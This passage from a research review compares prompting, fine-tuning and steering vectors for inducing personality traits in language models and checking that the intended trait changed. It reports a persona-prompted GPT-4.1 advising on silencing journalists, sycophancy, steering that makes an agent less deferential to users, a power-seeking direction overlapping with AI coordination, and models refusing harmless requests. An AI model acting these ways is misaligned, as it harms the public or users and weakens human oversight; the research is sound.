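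Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that seven types of prompt produced vectors for the same behaviour in Llama 2 7B that pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the only direction for a trait.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Handa and colleagues tried all three methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their prompts included example answers for every Big Five trait. A classifier judged how often the output showed the target trait, and the table gives the increase over the unmodified model on a scale from 0 to 1:

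| Trait | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | +0.91 | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Agreeableness | +0.50 | +0.97 | +0.44 |
| Neuroticism | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.50 |
| Openness | +0.24 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.81 | +0.78 | +0.29 |

Prompting did best on four traits, but fine-tuning did much better on agreeableness, and Llama 3 8B showed the same gap (+0.95 against +0.32). Fine-tuning may have had an advantage because the training examples and the classifier came from the same earlier research project, so a model could score well partly by picking up the dataset's style.

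The methods also had different side effects. Steering Gemma towards agreeableness lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 45 percentage points, compared with 13 for fine-tuning and 7 for prompting. A researcher who had used only steering might have wrongly attributed the whole drop to agreeableness.

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared methods of inducing emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how often its free text showed the intended emotion, how often it chose that emotion when asked how it felt, and how fluent it was on a five-point scale. These are some of their strongest settings:

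| Method | Emotion in free text | Emotion in self-report | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Instruction only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional rewrites | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |
| Steering, two middle layers | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Steering, all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |

Steering every layer beat the best prompt on free text, but only by badly degrading the prose. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat any setting with a fluency score below 4 as a failure of the method, which seems right.

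The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. For extraversion, fine-tuning and DPO did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but worse on open-ended situations and in an analysis of writing style. Steering a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on those two measures. When prompted with examples, the model received the top mark of 5 on nearly every open-ended situation, so the manipulation produced a caricature with almost no variation.

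Questionnaires, like other self-reports, can overstate the effect of prompting in particular. *More Than Just Style* (2026) measured how often models chose "Feeling" answers over "Thinking" ones, a distinction from the Myers-Briggs personality test. One model's share of "Feeling" answers rose from 63.0% to 82.6% after training and to 93.5% with a prompt. The gap in favour of prompting was even larger for the other models tested both ways. These results show that both methods work on the questionnaire, but they are weak grounds for preferring prompts in an experiment about behaviour.

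The choice of method also depends on the kind of trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that steering Llama 3.1 8B slightly outscored prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100). For imitations of public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. They suggest that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but can't supply biographical knowledge. Steered answers were also much less relevant to the question on average, scoring 44.0 against around 80 for prompted answers.

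A character description in the prompt can override a steering vector when the two conflict. Frising and Balcells steered Llama 3.3 70B between introversion and extraversion and asked it to pick the five of ten statements that suited it best. Without a character description, steering moved its choices from one extreme to the other. Once they added a description of an extraverted character, steering had no observable effect at any strength that left the text coherent. Steering also made little visible difference to open-ended answers, even without a character description.

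Frising and Balcells steered the model only mildly, adding the vector at just the last token of the input, whereas Zeng and colleagues added theirs throughout the answer. This may explain part of the result. Frising and Balcells also tested the override on only one trait. Their result is still a good reason to keep persona language out of the system prompt in a steering experiment. A company that sells a "caring" assistant might otherwise steer it to be colder, see no change in users' behaviour and wrongly conclude that coldness has no effect.

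### Traits that will not move

Some traits are hard to raise because models already score high on them. Commercial models are trained extensively to be helpful and polite, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues found them highly agreeable by default. Handa and colleagues found that none of their methods changed openness much, and they attribute this to models being naturally open.

Zeng and colleagues mapped this systematically in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering and again at their highest dose, then sorted the traits into three groups:

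- natural, if the trait started at 70 or above and rose by no more than 10 points;
- steerable, if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10;
- intractable, if it started below 70 and rose by less, or if the model would not produce the examples needed to compute a vector.

In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 natural and one intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 were steerable, 29 natural and five intractable. The researchers could not compute a vector for evil in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil examples. All nine traits about carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and collaboration, were natural in both models.

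The results for traits close to warmth complicate the running example. Empathy was natural in both models, while excessive validation was among the five most steerable traits in gpt-oss-20b. A "warmth" vector in a model like this might leave empathy unchanged and increase excessive validation, which still had room to increase. In the earlier sum *bt* + *cs*, a ceiling on the target trait keeps *t* near zero but doesn't limit *s*, so off-target changes could account for almost the whole effect.

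A high score can also reflect the limits of the judge. If a rubric gives full marks to any polite reply, the model may become warmer without the score changing. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, including for its own answers, though its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1 Mini's on three traits in a neutral model. A researcher who suspects a ceiling effect can ask people to compare pairs of answers, or can lower the trait. But lowering it tests a different question, and Bas and Novak cite research showing that many models are easier to steer in one direction than the other.

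Other traits could increase but have no usable steering direction. Bas and Novak describe work by Tan and colleagues in which steering failed to shift many behaviours at any layer or dose, and some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. Braun investigated why, using 36 sets of two-choice questions, and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in roughly the same direction. When they point in many directions, their average represents none of them well.

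Braun also found that steering worked better when positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the vector. Bas and Novak found that the size of the gap between their positive and negative examples was unrelated to success across 50 behaviours (*r* = −0.045). This may not contradict Braun's result, because a wide average gap is of little use if the examples on each side are so scattered that they overlap.

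Researchers can detect most ceilings without running the full procedure. Zeng and colleagues scored unsteered answers to 20 to 40 questions per trait, then predicted each trait's group from that score and from whether the model would write positive examples. Their predictions matched the full procedure's results for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b.

### One persona in several wordings

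Even if a prompt can shift a trait, the size of the shift may depend on how the prompt expresses the trait. Lin treats this as a failure of parallel-forms reliability, the requirement that two versions of a test with equivalent content give similar scores. Lin cites a study in which models changed their answers more than 70% of the time after trivial changes, such as relabelling the options.

Persona prompts vary in how much their wording affects results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) wrote the same demographic persona in three ways and scored how well simulated participants reproduced human results. The gap between the best and worst wording ranged from 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the study simulated. In the worst case, it was more than half the gap between four substantially different designs for the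 simulated participant. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), the direction of the findings was mostly the same across three wordings of a native-speaker persona, but their size and statistical significance varied.

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) is more reassuring. Its prompts made simulated people neurotic or emotionally stable, which changed the pleasantness of their reactions by 0.20 to 0.40. Plain and formal paraphrases shifted those reactions by no more than 0.06, and deleting the personality text almost eliminated the difference.

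*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) also reports a robust effect, in this case of conscientiousness on benchmark scores. The researchers varied the prompt's tone (poetic, academic or childlike), the order of its adjectives, its closing text and the randomness of the output. The high-conscientiousness prompts averaged 0.846 and the low ones 0.700. Dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation of 0.082 gives an effect size of about 1.78. This isn't comparable with effect sizes from studies of people, where it would be enormous, because the 0.082 describes variation among prompts and repeated runs. Reordering the adjectives also doesn't change their meanings, so it can't rule out a confound in those meanings.

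High correlations between results don't show that different wordings of a persona are interchangeable. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, gave seven models the same facts about a user's age, gender or ethnicity in six ways, including names, explicit statements and past conversations. The results correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. Yet names in the system prompt produced significant differences between groups in only 1 of 24 comparisons, while explicit statements in the user's message produced them in 20. The correlations were probably high because almost any model answers "yes" to some questions, whoever is asking. Experimenters care about the much smaller differences between personas, which depended heavily on the wording.

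### Choices to fix before collecting data

The researcher in the running example should first write down a definition of warmth, including its facets, neighbouring traits and contrary evidence. She should then record the exact model version and score its unmodified answers for each facet. If empathy already scores 90, she can study a different facet, lower the trait or choose another model. It is much better to decide this before she sees any error rates.

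The researcher should write several prompts that differ in adjectives, format and word order, and decide how she will combine their results. A sensible default is to average the effect across prompts and also report the effect of each one. She should also set the minimum rise in warmth score that a prompt must produce in the pilot to be kept.

For fine-tuning, the plan should specify the rewriting model and its instructions, the number of training steps, and how closely warm and neutral replies must match in length and corrections. For steering, it should specify the contrast texts, the layer, the tokens that receive the vector, and the method for choosing α. The questions used to build the vector should not reappear in the evaluation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept separate sets of 20 questions for this reason.

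If a researcher can use two methods, a prompt and a fine-tuned model make a useful pair, because a loaded adjective in the prompt and the rewriter's habits in the training data are unlikely to introduce exactly the same confound. They can still share one if the same adjective appears in the rewriter's instructions, so she should write those instructions from the trait's definition instead of copying the prompt.

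## Checking that the intended trait changed

When the pilot answers come in, the researcher has to decide whether her warm prompts made the model warmer. She has four main ways to check. The model can fill in a questionnaire about itself, or a trait judge can score its answers. People can rate the answers blind, meaning that they don't know which prompt produced which answer. Or the model can do a task that never mentions warmth, such as explaining the same step for the fourth time to a rude user. A model can pass any of these checks without having become warmer:

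| Check | What a pass can show | How the model could pass without the trait changing |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answered by the model | The model registered the instruction and describes the character consistently | It repeats the prompt in other words, or agrees with anything flattering |
| Trait judge | The text contains the signs of warmth listed in the rubric | The judge rewards warm vocabulary, whatever the answer does for the user |
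| Blind human ratings | Readers find the answers warmer | Readers mistake flattery or agreement for warmth |
| Behaviour in a task that never names the trait | The model acts differently where nothing asks it to be warm | Another trait, such as deference, produces the same behaviour |

Human ratings are enough to support a claim about expressed warmth, but a claim about a disposition also needs behavioural evidence. However, behaviour is hard to attribute to one trait, and a behavioural check may fail only because the task has little to do with the trait.

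### Personas that changed self-reports more than behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* tested whether models' self-reports predict their behaviour, and whether a persona changes both. Twelve models, from small Qwen and Llama models to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation (controlling impulses and pursuing goals). In separate conversations, they did tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy.

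Only about 24% of the associations between self-reported traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Yet training the models as assistants had made their questionnaire answers more consistent from run to run, and their self-reported self-regulation varied with the Big Five traits much as it does in people. A coherent questionnaire profile is therefore poor evidence that behaviour will match it.

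The researchers then gave the models an agreeable persona or a self-regulated one, using three prompt templates for each. To measure sycophancy, they had a model answer a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer, then showed it the same dilemma preceded by a user's contrary opinion and recorded whether it switched sides. To measure risk-taking, they used the Columbia Card Task, in which a player chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards add points and bad ones subtract them. In people, agreeableness is associated with conformity, and self-regulation with taking fewer risks.

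They used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether the persona was active. The ranges cover the three templates:

| Persona | Score used to detect it | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | Yes |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy in the dilemmas | −0.05 to 0.32 | Not consistently |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | Yes |
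| Self-regulated | Self-reported conscientiousness | 4.2 to 4.8 | Yes |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking in the card game | −0.14 to 0.20 | No |

If a score has a coefficient of β, raising it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was active by e^β. That is about 55 times for a coefficient of 4, but only 1.4 times for 0.32. Anyone could tell from the questionnaire scores whether the persona was active, but could tell almost nothing from the behaviour.

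These coefficients don't measure how far a persona moved each score. If a model's questionnaire answers hardly vary from run to run, even a small shift is easy to detect. The regression also used all six questionnaire scores together, so each coefficient describes one trait with the other five held constant. For example, the researchers report that the self-regulated persona lowered agreeableness, based on coefficients between −1.1 and −1.8, but these could be negative even if average agreeableness stayed the same.

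The study shows that persona prompts changed self-reports. The behavioural result is harder to interpret, because an agreeable character can keep its moral views when someone disagrees. In the simulated Milgram experiments that Lin describes, highly agreeable models were quicker to disobey. The researchers also pooled results from the twelve models, so opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out.

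Berczi, Kim and colleagues found a similar but clearer gap between the persona a model claims and how it behaves. Their test suite, Personascope, released in June 2026, measures how fully a model adopts a persona and how much its behaviour changes. They gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, in four ways: biographical examples, two kinds of fine-tuning and a system prompt. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version given examples refused, while the system-prompt version recommended turning the public against them.

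### Asking better questions

The Big Five may be the wrong thing to ask about in a questionnaire, since even in people a broad trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore used questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which cover attitudes and intentions towards one particular act. In people, such intentions correlate at about 0.47 with behaviour. They asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

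They ran eleven models many times with different system prompts and sampling settings, and correlated each model's answers with its behaviour. The questions and the task either shared a conversation or took place in separate ones. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement predicted its behaviour in the other:

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
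|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The specific questions did far better than the Big Five, which reached no more than 0.07 on honesty, sycophancy and the card game even within one conversation. But the sycophancy result shows how a questionnaire can create the agreement it is meant to detect. The models' self-descriptions were fairly similar in both arrangements (0.59), but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. Asking about a behaviour had apparently pushed the models towards it, which fits Lin's point that earlier answers influence later ones in the same conversation.

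The negative correlations for implicit bias mean that the stronger a model's self-reported intention to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its associations were. A self-report can therefore correlate consistently with behaviour, but in the opposite direction to the one expected.

Kocielnik and colleagues also tried replacing the varied settings with 30 character descriptions. This made self-reports more consistent between conversations in three-quarters of the model and task combinations, but it did not restore the link between self-reports and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lacked it. For honesty, the correlation across separate conversations fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The descriptions were general character sketches, so a prompt written to change one trait might do better.

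Another possible excuse for the questionnaires is that researchers wrote them for people. To remove it, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times, and their answers fell into five groups of related items. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests. Three judge models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table shows how the three sources correlated across models:

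| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The result for guardedness is the strongest evidence against relying on self-reports. People's ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so self-reports could have correlated with them at up to about 0.79 (√0.62), but they didn't track the ratings at all. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reports of verbosity may track people's ratings, but with only 25 models, the confidence interval for the correlation includes zero.

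All three studies found that a model's general description of itself is a poor guide to what it will do in another conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that asking about the exact behaviour helped, at least for honesty, whereas Contreras found that asking about typical model behaviour mostly didn't. These results are compatible because Contreras asked about general tendencies and compared different models, while Kocielnik and colleagues tied their questions to one task and studied variation within each model.

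For a manipulation check, the warm-prompt researcher needs to know whether a prompt that raises a model's self-reported warmth also changes its behaviour. Contreras didn't manipulate any trait, so that study can't answer the question directly. *The Personality Illusion* addresses it for two traits and two tasks.

### A multitrait-multimethod test

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement between self-reports and choices in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They gave models the personas of 75 celebrities and fictional characters, along with 200 personas drawn from two collections of chatbot conversations. They measured six facets of personality in three ways: a questionnaire, choices among courses of action in 30 everyday situations, and open-ended answers scored by a judge. The situational choices correlated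 with the questionnaire at 0.69 to 0.80 on average, depending on the set of personas.

This is probably partly because Zhang and colleagues wrote the situations to measure the same facets as the questionnaire, whereas a card game isn't designed to measure them. Their personas also differed greatly, and wide variation tends to raise correlations. When Contreras tested 25 models without personas, direct and situational questions on the same topics ranked them in unrelated orders (an average correlation of −0.07).

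The three methods allowed Zhang and colleagues to apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria. The average correlation between two methods measuring the same facet was 0.73 for the celebrities and characters, and 0.69 and 0.61 for the two conversation sets. The researchers summarised the comparisons with other facets as pass rates. For the celebrities and characters, these were:

| Criterion | Tests passed |
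|---|---|
| Two measures of one facet correlate above zero | 99% |
| They correlate more than different facets measured by different methods | 79% |
| They correlate more than different facets measured by the same method | 71% |
| All three criteria | 68% |

Results differed widely between facets, which the average doesn't show. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but creative imagination beat other facets measured by the same method only 18% of the time. An experimenter who raised a persona's creative imagination score could easily have raised something else that the method picks up.

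Even a perfect pass rate wouldn't prove that the model had acquired the trait, because all three methods relied on the same model reading the same persona. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the questionnaire scores with personality ratings from public votes. The correlation was 0.95 when the prompt listed the persona's traits, but only about 0.30 when the model had to infer them from dialogue or a summary of it. The higher correlation mainly shows that a model can turn a list of traits into questionnaire answers.

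### Circular checks

A check is circular if researchers use the same rubric or judge to build the manipulation and to score it. For instance, a researcher might write a prompt that tells the model to use friendly wording and acknowledge feelings, then ask the judge to score those same two behaviours. A high score would show that the model had followed the prompt.

The check can also be circular, though less obviously, when the same judge selects the texts used to build a steering vector and scores the steered output. Suppose the judge's score equals a text's real warmth plus half a point for every exclamation mark. Filtering by that score favours texts with many exclamation marks, so the vector will tend to add them. If steering then produces ten more exclamation marks and no extra warmth, the score still rises by five points.

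In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5 7B. They used GPT-4.1 Mini both to discard unsuitable examples when building the vectors and to rate the steered model's answers, which they acknowledge as a potential weakness. GPT-4.1 Mini also extracted the model's decisions from its answers. These decisions offer a partial check on the ratings, because extracting a sum of money leaves less room for error than rating forgiveness from 0 to 100.

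For altruism, ratings and decisions mostly matched. In a game where the model could give away any part of $100, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. But in a game where it had previously cost the other player $100, its altruism rating tripled at the highest dose while its payment rose by only 50%.

For forgiveness, the judge's ratings rose with the dose in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in several of them. When deciding how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of about $30. A forgiving person might reasonably do the same, so the choice is also an imperfect measure of forgiveness. But a researcher who looked only at the ratings would have missed the conflict.

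Testing on held-out prompts, which are not used to build the manipulation, shows whether it works beyond the original examples, but does little to correct a judge's biases. Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector from moral dilemmas and tested it in economic games, and the judge's ratings still exaggerated some effects. A stricter test is to leave one facet of the trait out of the manipulation and check whether that facet changes too. If the warm prompt mentions only friendly wording, a rise in patience is better evidence of warmth than a rise in friendly wording.

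The wording of held-out questions also affects persona scores. When Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones, one score fell from 0.94 to 0.55 and another from 0.80 to zero.

Adding a judge from another developer can reveal the first judge's quirks. Zhang and colleagues rescored their open-ended answers with two more judges, and the correlations changed by only 0.019 on average. Several judges can still share a bias. For responsiveness, Contreras found that models' self-reports agreed much more with the judges than with people (0.53 against 0.18), and that differences in length and formatting didn't explain the gap. A team that validated the questionnaire only with judges would have thought it worked. The evidence for a shared bias is tentative, because the difference only just reached significance (*p* = 0.04) and Contreras didn't correct for testing five traits.

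Blind human ratings are the best protection against a bias that judge models share. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists rated 20 texts by models given personas with different degrees of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The agreement between their average ratings and those of three judge models was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the confidence interval was wide (0.57 to 0.99). The test was also easy, because most of the texts came from personas with clearly low, moderate or high symptoms.

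People agree much less about subtler differences. In Contreras's study, agreement between individual raters ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. A researcher can compensate by averaging several ratings of each answer. If one rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.30, five ratings give a reliability of 0.68 and ten give 0.81. Collecting ten ratings for all 1,000 answers in the running example would be expensive, but she could collect them for a random sample and test the judge against those. The sample should include answers from both prompts, because a judge can rank warm answers well and still score the gap between warm and neutral ones as larger than it is.

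### Matching a single trait or a whole profile

Success on single traits can be misleading when researchers want to simulate a whole person. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five models on essays by people whose Big Five traits were labelled high or low. For each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits, the model wrote an essay and then answered a personality questionnaire in character. It succeeded only if all five traits came out correctly as high or low.

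No model matched more than 3 of the 32 profiles. In the main comparison, only Gemma 7B without fine-tuning matched three, and no fine-tuned model matched more than two. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B without the usual safety restrictions also reached three. Random guessing would match one profile on average and three or more about 8% of the time, so a score of three is unremarkable with this many models and training methods.

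The models did much better on individual traits, with accuracy close to the roughly 60–80% that Rajput and colleagues give for earlier studies. Guessing gets each trait right half the time. If a model gets each trait right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will match the whole five-trait profile 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 60%, the figure falls to 8%. In two examples that Rajput and colleagues examine, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 got four traits right and one wrong, which counts as a failure when the whole profile has to match.

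Whether a persona must reproduce a full trait profile depends on the researcher's claim. A researcher who claims to have simulated anxious, conscientious introverts needs all three traits together, while one studying warmth needs only to change warmth and leave the other traits as they were.

### Stability across and within conversations

A persona that passes a check in one conversation may not appear in the next, or may fade as a conversation goes on. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues tested both possibilities in seven models, using an ADHD rating scale from 0 to 36 that has one form for the person concerned and another for observers. The models filled in the self-report form, and three judge models acted as observers without seeing the persona prompts. These are the averages over 3,473 short conversations:

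| Persona | Self-report | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low symptoms | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High symptoms | 29.0 | 20.0 |

The personas were stable across conversations. Differences between repeated runs of the same set-up accounted for only about 7% of the variation in either score, though that share is small partly because the personas ranged widely.

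The two forms differ on how much each persona changed the model. Compared with no persona, the moderate-symptom persona raised self-reported scores by less than 4 points, and the low-symptom persona lowered them by more than 13. In the observers' ratings, the moderate persona added 13 points and the low one removed about 2. The results differ because models without a persona reported many symptoms that observers couldn't see in their writing. An experimenter who relied on self-reports would therefore wrongly conclude that the low-symptom persona had the larger effect.

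In a second experiment, each model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner who listened and asked simple questions. Self-reports changed by no more than 0.2 points on average between turn 6 and turn 18, even though observers' scores fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. For the high-symptom persona, the fall ranged from 1.6 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 in GPT 5.1. This decline doesn't prove that the persona was wearing off, because the partner's neutral questions may have given the model fewer occasions to show symptoms.

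A researcher who measures an outcome at turn 18 of a conversation should also check the trait at that turn, by scoring what the model wrote. Consistent answers don't show that the manipulation worked. In Rajput and colleagues' study, fine-tuning reduced the variability of questionnaire answers by roughly 15–33%, but the models still failed to match the intended profiles.

### Validation before the main experiment

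A researcher can use a manipulation check to decide which models to include in the results. Bin Tareaf (2026) did this in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, a study of political polarisation in simulated social networks of 100 agents. Each agent's prompt described its level of every Big Five trait, and the study varied the mix of personalities. Before the main runs, every persona configuration answered a 120-item personality questionnaire three times. A model passed if its measured trait levels had a rank correlation of at least 0.60 with the intended levels. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, averaged 0.93.

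Results from another model showed that this rule was too weak. The model put nine personas in almost perfect order of agreeableness, with a correlation of 0.96, but the most and least agreeable differed by only 0.71 points on a five-point scale. A correlation measures whether the personas are in the right order, not how far apart they are. Bin Tareaf therefore added a second rule, requiring a gap of at least one point between the highest and lowest levels of each manipulated trait.

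Bin Tareaf left two models out of the main conclusions because they failed the validation test, although each had already completed 45 simulations. Bin Tareaf added the second exclusion rule after seeing that the model with the narrow range also barely responded to changes in personality mix. Dropping a model for that reason risks keeping only the models that show an effect. Bin Tareaf discloses this, applied the rule to every model, and reports the excluded models in a supplement.

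The test also has the weaknesses of self-reports. The persona prompts used descriptive terms from personality research, so a model can score well by matching those terms to the questionnaire items. Bin Tareaf does not claim that the test shows more than such matching, and also had a trait scorer compare the agents' public posts with their intended personalities in every run.

A better test for the warm assistant would rely on what the model writes and does. The researcher could keep a prompt only if blind readers, shown the warm and neutral assistants' answers to the same question, pick the warm assistant's answer as warmer at least, say, 75% of the time. To make a claim about a disposition, she could also require the warm assistant to stay patient with rude users more often than the neutral one does, in conversations that never mention warmth.

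## Checking whether other traits changed with it

A prompt or vector that makes a model warmer may also make it more sycophantic, and a researcher can't detect this from warmth ratings alone. She also has to measure the neighbouring traits in her definition and compare their changes with the change in warmth.

### The cross-effect table

A cross-effect table has one row for each manipulation and one column for each trait measured. Each cell gives the change from the unmodified model's average. Dividing every change by the standard deviation of the unmodified model's scores puts the columns on a common scale. In this invented example, the researcher has built three steering vectors:

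| Steered for | Warmth | Sycophancy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| Confidence | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.5 |

The cells on the diagonal are manipulation checks, and the rest are discriminant checks. Steering for warmth raised warmth by 1.8 standard deviations and sycophancy by 1.1, so sycophancy rose 0.61 standard deviations for each standard deviation of warmth (1.1 ÷ 1.8). This ratio of off-target to target change is more useful than the 1.1 alone, because the researcher could reduce the 1.1 by steering less strongly without making the manipulation more specific.

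Suppose steering for warmth raises the model's error rate by six percentage points. If each unit of warmth adds *b* points, each unit of sycophancy adds *c*, and nothing else affects the error rate, then 1.8*b* + 1.1*c* = 6. Many pairs of values fit, such as *b* ≈ 2.7 with *c* = 1, or *b* ≈ 0.9 with *c* = 4. Steering with the sycophancy vector provides a second equation. If it raises the error rate by five points, then 0.3*b* + 1.6*c* = 5, and the only solution to both equations is *b* ≈ 1.6 and *c* ≈ 2.8. Warmth would then account for about half of the six points. This is only a rough guide, because real effects may not add together this way. The method also fails if both vectors move the two traits in the same proportions, since the second equation then adds no information.

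With 200 answers in each condition, the standard error of a cell is about 0.1, so the researcher can't distinguish the smallest changes in this table from zero. If the judge's sycophancy rubric counts friendly wording, part of the 1.1 change in sycophancy is warmth measured twice. Counting how often the model endorses a false belief would be a useful second measure of sycophancy.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) includes a real table of this kind. The researchers steered an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as web search, for five traits. These are the effects of three of the vectors, in standard deviations:

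| Steered for | Effect on that trait | Larger effect on another trait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 (tool use) | 1.1 |
| Persistence | 0.52 | 1.29 (autonomy) | 2.5 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 (autonomy) | 3.2 |

Each of the five vectors affected some other trait at least as much as the one it was meant to change. All of them mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential, so an experiment using the "persistence" vector would mostly test the effects of autonomy.

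The vectors still weren't interchangeable. Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user and the rest were web searches. With steering for autonomy, only 5% were questions, while 44% were searches and 48% ran code. With steering for tool use, 88% were searches. Summary scores for broad traits did not show this difference.

### Overlap between trait directions

Researchers often try to predict cross-effects from the steering vectors themselves. The cosine similarity of two vectors *v* and *w* is

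cos(*v*, *w*) = (*v* · *w*) ÷ (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖)

where *v* · *w* is the sum of the products of their matching entries and ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*. The scale runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). If the similarity is 0.6, adding one unit of *v* also moves the activations 0.6 units along *w*.

Measured overlaps are often large. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait, while Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) computed one vector per trait in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared tones of voice in *ORBIT*. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) compared tendencies that matter for AI safety, such as seeking power.

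| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking power and coordinating with other AIs | 0.87 | Ogasawara and colleagues |
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | Feng, Zhao and colleagues |
| Extraversion and openness | 0.68 | Bhandari, Fay and colleagues |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 | Feng, Zhao and colleagues |
| Casual and empathetic | 0.46 | Ghasemi and colleagues |
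| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.04 | Bhandari, Fay and colleagues |
| Concise and expert | −0.45 | Ghasemi and colleagues |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | −0.55 | Bhandari, Fay and colleagues |

Feng, Zhao and colleagues attribute the overlaps they found to stereotypes in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable and anxious people make mistakes. Steering for "nervous" raised the judge's nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100 and its carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The increase in carelessness was 18% of the increase in nervousness (15.4 ÷ 83.8), and they regard this side effect as tolerable because it is small and predictable. When they added the "inventive" and "nervous" vectors together, carelessness rose by exactly the sum of the increases each caused alone.

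Whether 18% is acceptable depends on the outcome being measured. If the steered model is checking contracts for errors, one point of carelessness might do five times as much harm as one point of nervousness, and carelessness would then account for nearly half of the total effect. The percentage also varies with the dose. At half the dose, nervousness rose by 32.6 points and carelessness by 7.7, or 24% as much.

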